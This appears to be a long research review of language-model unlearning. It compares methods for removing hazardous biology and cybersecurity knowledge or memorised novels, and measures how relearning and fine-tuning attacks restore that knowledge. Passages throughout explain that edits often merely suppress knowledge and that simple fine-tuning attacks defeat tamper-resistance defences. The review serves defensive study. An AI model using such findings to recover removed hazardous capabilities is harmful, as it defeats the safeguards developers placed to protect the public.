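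McKinney and colleagues also connect this edit to the oracle model. In a linear model with a strictly convex loss, a step of nearly the same form approximates retraining without the forget set. They extend the method to neural networks by treating a network as linear near its current weights, but they don't guarantee how close the result comes to a real oracle. If the approximation were good, the edit that best spares retained knowledge would also move the model towards one that never had the target knowledge, and the tradeoff would largely disappear.

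Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, prove a condition under which a very small edit avoids harming the knowledge a model should keep. Each retain example has a gradient, the direction in which a small step changes the model's loss on that example fastest. Together these gradients span a subspace, the set of all directions that can be made by combining them. To a first approximation, a small edit leaves the loss on the retain examples unchanged exactly when it is perpendicular to this subspace, with angles measured in a way that accounts for how the optimiser scales its updates.

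Their method applies the result at each step:

1. Estimate the retain subspace from a small batch of retain examples.
2. Split the forget gradient into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it.
3. Use only the perpendicular part for forgetting.
4. Let the retain examples adjust the weights within the subspace.

Forgetting can still proceed unless the forget gradient lies entirely inside the retain subspace, as it does when g = (3, 0). In the two-direction example, if the retain gradient points along the shared direction, this method moves only along the specific direction. It gains 1.00 instead of 1.04, and the attacker undoes none of that gain. The edit still uses the whole budget, because the guarantee covers only harm proportional to the step size, while the budget limits harm proportional to its square.

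Complete overlap should be rare for any finite retain set. A million retain examples that each contribute one gradient can span at most a million dimensions, while a language model has billions of weights. But the examples represent a much larger body of knowledge, so an edit can leave the model's behavior on every example unchanged while damaging related facts that none of them covers.

On TOFU, adding the projection to SimNPO improved forgetting by up to 62% and retention by up to 31%, measured by how readily the model reproduces the relevant texts. On WMDP-cyber, it lowered hazardous accuracy by only 0.36%, without lowering MMLU accuracy. Apparently, either interference with the retain set was not the main obstacle there, or the original method had left little hazardous accuracy to remove. None of these figures measures how much of the forgetting survives relearning.

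Sondej and colleagues recommend a variant of RepSelect based on almost the same formula, which divides each direction by its variance on retain data.

### What the linear picture leaves out

These results apply to small edits, but removing a large body of knowledge may require a large one. Both g and H change as the weights change, so a direction that did little harm at the start may become harmful partway through. Recomputing g and H after each step helps, but many steps that each do little harm can still add up to a damaging edit.

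A fact can also reach the output by more than one route through a network's many layers. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. An edit may therefore have to act in several places at once. Having many layers might also help the developer, since a hazardous fact and a harmless one that share a pattern in one layer may use different patterns in another. H includes these effects in principle, but only for small changes and only as well as the approximation captures them.

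The attacker in the two-direction example can only reverse the edit. Real training can also teach the model to produce the same answer using weights that the edit did not change, so the forgetting may not last as long as the formula suggests, even when R is well above zero. The model might also infer a missing fact from related facts it has kept.

When the overlap is complete, the linear picture may be too pessimistic. Longer training could first teach the model to use separate patterns for the harmless material, then erase the pattern that was previously shared. The preparatory steps would not raise the forget loss at all, so selecting each step by its immediate gain would always exclude them. With g = (3, 0), small edits to the current network cannot avoid the tradeoff, but a network that performs the same tasks with different internal patterns might not have it.

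Another problem is that the forget loss can rise without the model forgetting anything. McKinney and colleagues call their main objective output suppression, and an inhibitor that leaves the knowledge in place would meet it just as well as removal would. If the inhibitor lies in a direction that the attacker's texts don't affect, it will survive that attack and look like removal.

### How mixed are real networks?

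In a real model, R depends partly on how much the activations for different subjects overlap. When training adjusts a layer, the change in its weights depends partly on the activations that the text produces there, so texts with similar activations tend to move the weights in similar directions. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, have disagreed since October 2026 about how mixed these activations are.

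According to the theory of superposition, a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023), a popular account of the theory, explains how two neurons can represent five concepts, each with its own pair of activity levels. The overlap occasionally causes confusion, because two concepts active at once can add up to something that looks like a third.

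This crowding makes clean removal impossible in a very small network. If the five concepts are arrows of equal length, spaced evenly around a circle, then erasing one by removing all activity along its arrow leaves two of the others with 95% of their length and the other two with only 59%. No choice of direction leaves all four unchanged, because the direction would have to be perpendicular to every one of them, and any two of them span the plane.

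In a large network layer with 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about 1.6%, so erasing one would shorten a pattern along the other by roughly 0.01%. If a model packed unrelated concepts together at random, erasing one would slightly damage thousands of subjects. But in experiments by Li and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues, the subjects closest to the target were damaged most. This suggests that most of the damage came from patterns that related subjects share because they have content in common, although networks may not pack their concepts at random.

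Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the superposition view but now rejects it. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that what looked like arbitrary packing was mostly "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns one pattern and then branches into related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The best-known evidence for arbitrary mixing was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, which both contain.

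Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He treats the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity separately, calling them poles. Roughly 90% of the poles seem to have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on how much weak activity is included and what is considered a single thing, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

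Better tools explain part of the apparent change in how many neurons can be interpreted. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The model is the same, so any real improvement must have come from the methods, though the two figures may rest on different standards.

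If Cammarata is right, editing one subject is less likely to damage an unrelated one. Related knowledge is still harder to separate, because recursive generalisation puts related things on the same neuron. One of his examples is a neuron that responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. An auditor could fairly say that this neuron has a single function, but a developer who had to remove facts about Trump while keeping facts about his associates would still find both on it.

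Cammarata's experiments with image models suggest that selective removal may be easier in larger models. He trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found that the smaller ones used neurons for broad concepts, such as cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for many specific cars. If language models represent pathogens in the same way, a larger model would have more specific representations for an edit to target. But those representations may not separate hazardous from harmless uses of biology, because predicting text doesn't require that distinction.

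*The Beauty of Something Grown*, a commentary on the essay, quotes Cammarata, who has come to think of neurons less as labels for things than as control flow, with each neuron often acting as a gate to a region of the network. If he is right, closing a gate would only suppress the knowledge behind it, and an attacker could open it again.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" in a reply quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does but miss the role it plays in combination with others.

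For unlearning, this worry about combinations matters more than the disagreement over definitions. Hazardous knowledge may depend on a particular combination of neurons that each have ordinary uses, so deleting any of them would harm something else. An edit could still target the combination, since a direction in the weights can involve many neurons, but a developer who chose edits from descriptions of single neurons would probably miss it.

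Later results support a moderate version of Cammarata's claim. In the November companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each word. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations raised the model's average loss by just 2.9%. Most neurons had one role or one that far outweighed the others, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some have several meanings. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

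If weak activations matter as little as that finding suggests, removing the neuron in the Trump example might leave most of what the model knows about his associates intact. But a 2.9% rise in average loss could hide a large decline in one small subject, as an MMLU average can. Tigges and colleagues also found that written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, when the alternative was random text. But it is much easier to tell virology from random text than to tell hazardous virology from the virology in a vaccine paper, which a selective edit has to do.

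Cammarata's audit and Nanda's objections concern whether people can understand what neurons do, and neither measures removal. A neuron can be easy to understand without being specific to one subject. The neuron that adds "John" has a clear job that applies to both a password cracker and a Gospel, while another neuron might be hard to describe yet matter only for hazardous facts. R has no single value for a network, because it depends on the facts to be removed, the knowledge to be kept and the texts an attacker has. To estimate it, researchers would have to compare the hazardous facts with closely related harmless ones, edit the model where the two differ, and then train it on texts like those an attacker would use.

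## What does robustness cost across the methods tested so far?

Tests of unlearning methods rarely measure how much a network's representations overlap, but many measure how much ability the model loses in the edit and how much of the removed knowledge an attacker recovers, both of which the overlap could affect. To show how much ability is lost in exchange for robustness, both measurements must come from the same edited model, and every method must face the same attack. Few published results meet these conditions.

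### Two kinds of frontier

A researcher can draw a method's frontier in four steps:

1. Apply the method at several strengths, for example by changing the weight of its forgetting term or the number of training steps.
2. Measure what each edited model has kept, including knowledge close to the target.
3. Run the same relearning attack on every model.
4. Plot how much of each removal survives against what the model had kept before the attack.

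Many papers skip the third step and plot forgetting against retention immediately after the edit. This curve is also a frontier, but it measures only selectivity. To distinguish lost knowledge from hidden knowledge, the curve has to be plotted after an attack.

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) reports a short section of an after-attack frontier for its method, PRISM. The tests used MUSE-Books, a benchmark in which a model that has learned the text of the Harry Potter novels must forget it. Three scores, each out of 100, are relevant here. Wording recall measures how closely the model's continuations of passages from the novels match the original text, factual recall measures how well it answers questions about the novels, and retained recall measures how well it answers questions on related material it should keep.

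PRISM's radius setting determines how large a weight change it trains the model to withstand. With a radius of 0.001, the edited model scored 45.2 for retained recall, and 100 steps of relearning brought wording recall back to 21.4 and factual recall to 43.4. A radius of 0.01 was better on all three measures, with retained recall at 46.1 and relearning restoring wording recall to only 11.6 and factual recall to 36.4. Raising the radius to 0.1 cut the recovered wording recall to 5.1, but it also lowered retained recall to 42.6 and let slightly more of the facts come back than at 0.01. A developer therefore faces a tradeoff only between 0.01 and 0.1, and it is mild.

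Lee and colleagues drew the curve by varying how heavily their method, UNDO, damages a network before repairing it. Sondej and colleagues compared methods only at one fixed level of harm, so they did not draw a curve.

### Edits that a weighted sum never finds

Gradient difference, NPO with a retain term, and RMU all minimise a forgetting term plus λ times a retention term. Trying many values of λ can still miss parts of the frontier between forgetting and retention.

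Suppose only three edits are possible. Edit A leaves none of the target knowledge and does 10 units of harm, edit B leaves 6 units and does 6, and edit C leaves 10 and does none. Neither A nor C beats B on both counts, so B is on the frontier. The weighted sum of remaining knowledge plus λ times harm is 10λ for A, 6 + 6λ for B and 10 for C. B has the smallest sum only if λ is both above 1.5 and below 0.67, which is impossible, so no weight selects it. If B left 4 units and did 4, any λ between 0.67 and 1.5 would select it. A sweep over λ can therefore make a tradeoff look starker than it is, because it can skip usable edits between the extremes.

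A hard limit on harm avoids this problem in principle, since a limit of 6 units selects B. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, minimising the forgetting loss while requiring the retained loss to stay within a chosen percentage of its original value. The algorithm raises λ when the retained loss exceeds the limit and lowers it, to zero if necessary, when the loss is below the limit.

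But the algorithm still uses a weighted sum at each step. The proof that it reaches the best permitted edit assumes convex losses, and with convex losses a fixed weight could also have reached every point. In the three-edit example, λ would settle at 1, where A and C tie and B still scores worse than both. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail for real networks. The practical benefit is that a developer can state how much harm is acceptable without guessing which λ will produce it.

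### SAGO's gain before any attack

The largest improvement in retention reported in 2026 is on the before-attack frontier and comes from SAGO, a method introduced in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026). For each weight, SAGO compares the change that would increase forgetting with the change that would improve predictions on the retain set. It makes the forgetting change if both go in the same direction and the retaining change if they conflict. To a first approximation, no weight moves in a direction that would worsen predictions on the current batch of retain examples.

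Xiao and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, which answered 64.4% of WMDP biology questions and 59.8% of MMLU questions correctly. SimNPO with an ordinary retain term lowered these scores to 26.1% and 26.7%. With SAGO, they were 28.2% and 57.4%. The model therefore kept 96.0% of its original MMLU score with SAGO, compared with 44.6% without it, at about the same level of forgetting.

The low starting point makes this gain look larger than it is. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, or 42% of Zephyr's original score, so the model without SAGO had lost nearly everything MMLU measures. An older technique, PCGrad, removes the part of the forgetting gradient that opposes the retaining gradient. Xiao and colleagues' adaptation of it also recovered most of the lost score, reaching 56.4% on MMLU, one point below SAGO.

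CUT, the 2024 method that removed Zephyr's knowledge of introductory virology, kept 97% of the model's MMLU score while lowering its WMDP biology score to 29.3%. The two papers measured slightly different starting scores, so the comparison is rough, but SAGO's result on this benchmark is close to what CUT had already achieved. Xiao and colleagues also used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, as Li and colleagues had for CUT, so SAGO may also have damaged the model's knowledge of virology.

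Their other experiment does measure nearby knowledge. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 50 famous people from a benchmark called RWKU and tested it on neighbouring topics, on which it had originally scored 85.1 out of 100. Combining SAGO with three different forgetting objectives gave three points on a frontier:

| Objective combined with SAGO | Score on forgotten people (originally 83.2) | Score on neighbouring topics (originally 85.1) |
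|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 12.9 | 56.9 |
| NPO | 5.4 | 41.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 32.1 |

Even the gentlest of these edits lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge by a third, and removing the last nine points of target knowledge lowered it by another 25 points. SAGO did better than PCGrad with every objective here, by 3 to 13 points, so it improved the tradeoff where it was hardest but didn't remove it.

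Xiao and colleagues did not run a relearning attack on any of these models, and SAGO could increase or decrease robustness. Steering the edit away from weights that the retain set relies on might make the edit last longer, as in the two-direction example. But an inhibitor that responds only to biology would also avoid conflict with the retain set. Shone and Dunlap found that SimNPO, among other objectives, leaves answers intact in a model's middle layers.

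### Ruined models that look robust

In Yan and colleagues' tests on MUSE-Books, plain gradient ascent reduced the model's recall of the knowledge it was meant to keep from 69.4 to zero. After 100 steps of relearning, the model's factual recall of the novels targeted for removal was only 2.1, compared with 33.0 for a model treated with PRISM. Gradient ascent resisted relearning much better than PRISM, but the model's recall of the knowledge it was meant to keep was still only 2.6 after the attack.

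Rounding a model's weights can also damage the model in a way that looks like better forgetting. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve methods and also rounded the edited models' weights to four bits. On MUSE-Books, rounding raised an NPO model's recall of the facts it was meant to forget from 2.1 to 30.3, which means much of that knowledge had survived the edit. Rounding lowered an RMU model's recall of the same facts from 24.4 to 8.2, but it also lowered recall of the facts the model was meant to retain from 59.6 to 25.8.

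Composite scores can hide damage too. Yan and colleagues combine forgetting and retention into an Unlearn Score. On WMDP with Llama-2-7B, PRISM had the highest score, 0.521, even though its MMLU accuracy fell from 41.8% to 26.2%, barely above guessing. NPO with a retain term came second with 0.519. Its MMLU accuracy was higher, at 32.1%, but it removed much less of the biology knowledge. The score rescales each result between the best and worst methods in the comparison, so a near-chance MMLU result still adds to the score if another method did worse. PRISM also had the lowest success rates under several jailbreaks on this model, but this is less impressive because the model had lost most of its general knowledge.

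PRISM did less damage to Ministral-8B-Instruct, another open model, but the model's MMLU score still fell from 64.0% to 38.5%. Its WMDP biology score fell from 55.2% to 32.3%.

### What multiple-choice scores hide

Fan and colleagues' comparison also shows that multiple-choice questions can miss a breakdown in a model's ability to answer. They applied the twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with WMDP's biology texts as the forget set. On one multiple-choice question about virus genomes, the original model chose the right option, and the models edited with NPO and RMU both chose the same wrong one. When asked to write out an answer instead, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced an unrelated phrase.

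The two models gave the wrong letter for different reasons. NPO pushed the scores of all four letters close to zero, so none was a likely next word and it mattered little which scored highest. RMU kept the scores in roughly their original range but changed their order.

Fan and colleagues scored written answers with a classifier that judges whether a reply implies the correct answer. They also tested retained ability on tasks that require writing, such as following detailed instructions and solving school mathematics problems. NPO retained about as much ability as RMU on average across three multiple-choice tests, but far less on the writing tasks. Averaged over both kinds of test, RMU and related methods had the best balance of forgetting and retention before any attack, and the NPO family had the worst.

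Multiple-choice tests can also make a method look worse than it is. Models that have learned to answer "I don't know" often still pick the right letter, so they appear to have forgotten little. One method that teaches this response, based on direct preference optimisation (training a model to prefer one reply over another), did much better when tested on written answers, and the model kept nearly all of its original ability on the writing tasks.

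Asking a model to write out its answers reveals damage that asking for a multiple-choice letter misses, but a model that writes gibberish may still hold the facts. In Fan and colleagues' written test, the model also still saw the four options and two examples of the expected format, so the test was not fully open-ended.

### How the choice of attack changes the ranking

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned each edited model in two ways. The relearning attack used 100 steps on the forget set. The milder test used 250 steps on unrelated data, including mathematics problems, as a customer with no intention of recovering the removed knowledge might. Relearning recovered more knowledge overall, but different methods were vulnerable to each kind of training.

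Among methods with no special protection, NPO and its relatives withstood relearning better than RMU did. After unrelated fine-tuning, however, RMU could hold up better than NPO on multiple-choice questions. A developer who tested only one kind of training could therefore choose a method that fails under the other. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated more closely with resistance to relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning, perhaps because jailbreaks and relearning attacks both target the forgotten subject directly.

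The outcome of an attack depends on its length as well as its content. On MUSE-Books, a model edited with NPO and sharpness-aware minimisation (described below) had a factual recall of zero after 50 relearning steps. A paper that stopped there could have reported complete success. Recall then rose to 13.3 after 75 steps and 35.4 after 100, about three-quarters of the original 45.9. The zero was partly due to damage from the edit, since retained recall was only 8.7 at 50 steps and rose to 60.7 by 100. Early in the attack the model could answer almost nothing, and further training restored both its general ability and its memory of the novels.

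An after-attack frontier should use retained ability measured before the attack, because the attack can repair damage that ordinary users of the model would experience.

### Methods trained to resist recovery

Several methods include the attacker in the objective. They differ in what they assume the attacker will change.

**Tamper-resistant training (TAR)** simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. At each round, it fine-tunes a copy of the current model for several steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much harmful ability has returned. It then changes the original weights to make that attack less successful. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tests the result against 26 fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity, which vary the optimiser, learning rate, data and batch size and run for 500 steps by default. TAR withstood a wide range of these attacks, most of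 which broke earlier safeguards. It was less reliable against some learning rates not used in its training and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains only a small number of weights.

TAR has that weakness because it trains models only against attacks its developers choose. In later tests, Fan and colleagues found that it resisted both relearning and unrelated fine-tuning better than RMU, on which it builds, but with a marked loss of ability on the writing tasks. Shone and Dunlap found signs that TAR models still compute the answers they no longer give. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests TAR alongside SEAM, a newer defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, and concludes that such defences are vulnerable to simple attacks.

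**Latent adversarial training.** This method, also from 2024, trains the model to withstand changes to its activations instead of its weights. In the version built on RMU, an inner search finds the small addition δ to the activations that most helps the model predict hazardous text. RMU's forgetting term then becomes ‖a′ + δ − c·u‖², so the edit has to push activations towards the random vector even when δ moves them away from it.

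The protection did not extend to attacks on the weights. Yan and colleagues found that this version had a retained recall of 46.4 on MUSE-Books, against 14.9 for plain RMU, but 50 steps of relearning brought wording recall back to 93.9, close to the original 99.7. Fan and colleagues likewise found no consistent gain over RMU on WMDP. Their plots show that TAR's forget loss changes smoothly as the weights change, while the loss for latent adversarial training is irregular, which suggests protection only against changes close to those used in training.

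**Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).** SAM prepares for small changes to the weights in any direction. Let ℓ(θ) be the forgetting objective at weights θ, where lower means more forgotten, and let g be its gradient. At each step SAM finds the worst change of length ρ, which is approximately ρg/‖g‖, and trains the model to have forgotten the target even after that change. To a first approximation, it minimises

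ℓ(θ) + ρ‖g‖.

The second term favours flat regions, where a small movement of the weights does little to the forgetting.

A relearning attack, however, can move the weights much further than ρ. Yan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01 when they combined SAM with NPO. At their learning rate of 0.00001, the first step of the optimiser they used can shift each of a model's seven billion weights by about 0.00001, a total distance of 0.00001 × √7,000,000,000, or about 0.8. A single attack step can therefore move the weights some 80 times as far as ρ. The flat region may extend further than ρ, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

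SAM slowed the return of wording more than that of facts. After 100 steps on MUSE-Books, wording recall was 15.6 with SAM and 20.6 with plain NPO, while factual recall was 35.4 with SAM and 34.1 with plain NPO. Fan and colleagues found a broader benefit on WMDP, where SAM made NPO more resistant to both relearning and unrelated fine-tuning.

**Invariance-based unlearning (ILU)** mainly defends against fine-tuning that isn't meant to restore the removed knowledge. It adds a penalty from invariant risk minimisation, a technique for training models whose behaviour holds up across different kinds of data. Roughly, the penalty is large when a simple change to the edited model would make it better at some ordinary task. Training therefore favours edits that later fine-tuning on such a task is less likely to disturb.

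Fan and colleagues combined ILU with NPO, using a set of mathematics problems for the penalty. They then fine-tuned the edited model on the same kind of problem, on judging the sentiment of film reviews, and on deciding whether one sentence implies another. The last two are the better test because the penalty did not use them. ILU improved resistance to unrelated fine-tuning and also to relearning on the forget set, although it was not designed mainly for the latter.

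PRISM, by Yan and colleagues, combines three components. The first is a probe that learns to tell forget text from retain text by their activations, even when those activations are slightly disturbed. PRISM trains the model until the probe classifies forget text as harmless. The second is SAM's protection against small weight changes. The third removes the part of each forgetting step that lies along the retain gradient, a simpler form of the projection that Zhou and colleagues studied.

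When Yan and colleagues took out the third component, which was meant to protect retained knowledge, retained recall before any attack fell from 49.6 to 32.6. The wording that returned after 100 relearning steps rose from 6.8 to 15.7, so the component had also made the removal of wording last longer, as the two-direction example would predict. It did not help with facts, whose recall after the attack was 33.0 with the component and 29.1 without it. Taking out the protection against weight changes also made little difference to factual recall, which was 32.3.

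### Five methods under the same attack

Yan and colleagues also ran the same relearning attack on five edited models, which gives the most direct comparison of these methods. The attack trained each model on 100 samples from the novels, a quarter of the forget set. The first row shows the model's scores before any removal or attack.

| Method | Retained recall before attack | Retained recall after 50 steps | Factual recall after 50 steps | Factual recall after 100 steps | Wording recall after 100 steps |
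|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, not attacked | 69.4 | – | 45.9 | 45.9 | 99.7 |
| NPO with a retain term | 30.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 17.5 |
| NPO with SAM | 32.8 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 33.6 | 17.4 |
| RMU | 14.9 | 66.4 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 97.0 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 46.4 | 72.1 | 49.3 | 47.5 | 98.4 |
| PRISM | 49.6 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 13.3 |

Training a model on a quarter of the text can't teach it the exact wording of the rest. The RMU models recovered almost all of the rest, so they must have kept most of the text in their weights. The other models seem to have lost more of it, or to have retained it in a form that is harder to recover.

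PRISM retained the most ability before the attack and was the only method whose model resisted 50 steps while still working reasonably well. Within this group, greater robustness did not require giving up more ability. PRISM's advantage was gone by 100 steps, when its factual recall had returned to 82% of the original level, compared with 70% for NPO with a retain term. For hazardous knowledge, facts matter more than exact wording, and none of the five methods kept the facts suppressed for even 100 steps.

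Small gaps in the table mean little, because PRISM's wording recall after 100 relearning steps was 6.8, 11.6 and 13.3 in three of Yan and colleagues' experiments with somewhat different settings or attacks. Some of the recovered knowledge may also be new learning from the attacker's text, which the comparison can't measure without an oracle. New learning probably explains why both RMU models ended with factual recall above the original score.

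PRISM did worse on MUSE-News, which uses news articles. Before any attack, factual recall was still 45.5, down from 63.9, so most of the facts remained. After 100 attack steps, wording recall rose from zero to 56.0, close to the original 58.3.

### Results that cannot share the table

TAR, ILU and SAGO are missing because their experiments measured different things. The TAR experiments used WMDP and attacks of 500 steps. A MUSE-Books score for reproducing a novel can't be converted into accuracy on WMDP's four-choice biology questions. The MUSE-Books model also learned the novels through fine-tuning, whereas models learn WMDP's biology during pretraining.

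Fan and colleagues tested TAR, ILU, SAM and latent adversarial training on one model under the same attacks, so their ordering of these methods is informative. But they give most of the results as charts, and the attacker trained on the forget set itself, which may contain answers to the test questions. SAGO can be placed only on the before-attack frontier, because its 96% is what an edited model retains before anyone tries to recover the removed knowledge. That figure isn't comparable to PRISM's retained score, since PRISM has been tested under attack and SAGO has not.

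The WMDP experiments' scores for retained knowledge don't separate virology from the rest of MMLU, so neither frontier drawn from them includes the harm to neighbouring biology. Models trained without the hazardous texts, or with that knowledge kept in a removable module, could show how much neighbouring biology a network can keep when the hazardous knowledge doesn't have to be cut out of it.

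## Must a network be damaged before it forgets for good?

None of the five methods that Yan and colleagues compared withstood 100 steps of relearning. Lee and colleagues attribute such failures to the weights an edit starts from. In their experiments, removal lasted when they threw away or heavily damaged the old weights and then trained the network to work again.

### Copying a model that never had the knowledge

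A developer normally has to guess how a model without the target knowledge would behave. In their oracle-matching experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the guesswork by training such a model and having others imitate it:

1. They trained a reference model on both the material to keep and the material to remove.
2. They trained an oracle on only the material to keep.
3. They trained the reference model to match the oracle's predictions on both kinds of text until the two behaved almost identically.
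4. They trained a fresh student, with random starting weights, to match the same predictions.
5. They ran relearning attacks on the converted reference model, the fresh student and the oracle, and compared how fast each gained the missing ability.

In the language version, the networks had to retain English but lack Korean. In a second version, networks with 300 million weights had to retain addition and subtraction but lack multiplication and division. The attack was heavy for models this small. On the language task, it ran for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, on about eight million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Korean.

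Both imitators ended with a near-zero KL divergence from the oracle. The fresh student then learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, but the converted reference model recovered it quickly. The arithmetic networks behaved the same way.

The converted model and the fresh student learned from the same oracle predictions, but only the converted model relearned Korean quickly. Its head start must therefore have come from its initial weights, not from the oracle's predictions on Korean text. This means a model can match an oracle on almost every prediction and still contain structure that the oracle lacks, which no test of outputs alone can rule out.

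It is less clear what that structure was. The attacker trained on Korean itself, so fast relearning doesn't show that the converted model still held particular Korean words or rules of grammar. The model may have kept only useful parts, such as patterns for recognising Korean characters, which would still help an attacker.

The experiment also tested only one training objective, matching the oracle. This corrected the model's predictions but did not require removing whatever internal structure produced them. An objective that targeted that structure might have worked better.

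### Distillation into a fresh network

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next word, which contains more information than the correct word alone. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two models' lists. Developers already use distillation to turn a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run.

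Lee and colleagues used the fresh student's resistance as the basis for a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill. A developer first suppresses the target knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then uses the edited model to teach a student that starts with random weights. The teacher may still contain the knowledge, but the student learns only from its outputs.

One of the unlearning methods, maximum-entropy unlearning, trains a model to spread its probability evenly over every possible next word when it reads text it is meant to forget. This raised the teacher model's average loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38. A model that treated all of the roughly 256,000 entries in its vocabulary as equally likely would score about 12.45, so the teacher's predictions contained almost no information about Korean. The teacher's loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

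Students taught this way copied the teacher's behaviour without acquiring its hidden abilities. But Lee and colleagues gave each student as many training updates as the original model had received, so the method saved little computing compared with retraining from scratch.

### UNDO step by step

UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, tries to save some of that cost by keeping part of the old weights.

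1. Unlearn the target knowledge with a standard method, and keep the result as the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher's weights and damage the copy.
3. Train the damaged copy on the teacher's outputs until it works again.

The damage follows the formula

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the teacher's weights, θ′ the damaged copy's, and N a set of random values like those that a new network starts with. The mixing coefficient α sets how much of each old weight to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains 6% of a random one. With both set to 1, the weight matrices would be entirely random, much as in Unlearn-and-Distill.

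Lee and colleagues stopped the repair once the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material, or after one pass through the original training data. Changing β had little effect at most settings. Raising α made the removal more robust but increased the compute needed for the repair.

They measure robustness as (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned), where each P is a model's performance on the target task after relearning, and the filtered model is one that never trained on the target data. If an attack brings the unlearned model to 80% accuracy, the filtered model to 30% and the UNDO model to 45%, the score is (45 − 80) / (30 − 80), or 0.7. A score of 1 means that the UNDO model resists relearning as well as the filtered model does.

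On the language task, this score rose roughly in proportion to the compute used, and even α = 0.2 noticeably slowed relearning. On arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 for the benefit to be substantial. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

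The saving in compute is probably smaller than these percentages, because Lee and colleagues counted training steps. The teacher also has to process the text in each distillation step, which adds roughly a third to the step's compute when the teacher is as large as the student.

On these two tasks, UNDO withstood relearning better than the other methods tested at every attack strength. Lee and colleagues plotted the trade-off between forgetting and retention after attack for UNDO, gradient difference, maximum-entropy unlearning, SAM and RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of forget text. Gradient difference and maximum-entropy unlearning, which take little compute, balanced forgetting and retention well before any attack but lost that balance quickly under relearning. SAM and RepNoise also deteriorated badly by 500 steps.

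### A weaker result on hazardous knowledge

For WMDP, Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion weights. UNDO made both maximum-entropy unlearning and RMU more resistant to relearning, in biology and in cybersecurity. But the UNDO models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Other methods balanced robustness and retained ability about as well, so UNDO did not have the clear advantage it had shown on the small networks.

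Lee and colleagues attribute this to incomplete repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion that Gemma-2-2B originally trained on, which was too little to repair the damage when α was above 0.25. The original model answered 55% of MMLU questions correctly. After repair, the score was 49% with α = 0.25, 37% with α = 0.35, and 25%, no better than guessing, with α = 0.6.

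If repairing Gemma took the same share of its training data as repairing the language network did at α = 0.6, it would require 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what Lee and colleagues used. They expect companies with enough computing power and the original data to avoid the problem. That is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates from networks of 100 and 300 million weights.

Noise cannot explain any removal of knowledge in the Gemma experiments, because Lee and colleagues set β to zero. The damage shrank every weight by a quarter and added nothing random. Shrinking erases no information, since anyone could reverse it by dividing each weight by 0.75. Any removal must therefore have happened during distillation, possibly because a damaged network makes large errors, and correcting them moves the weights much further than training a working network to copy an oracle does.

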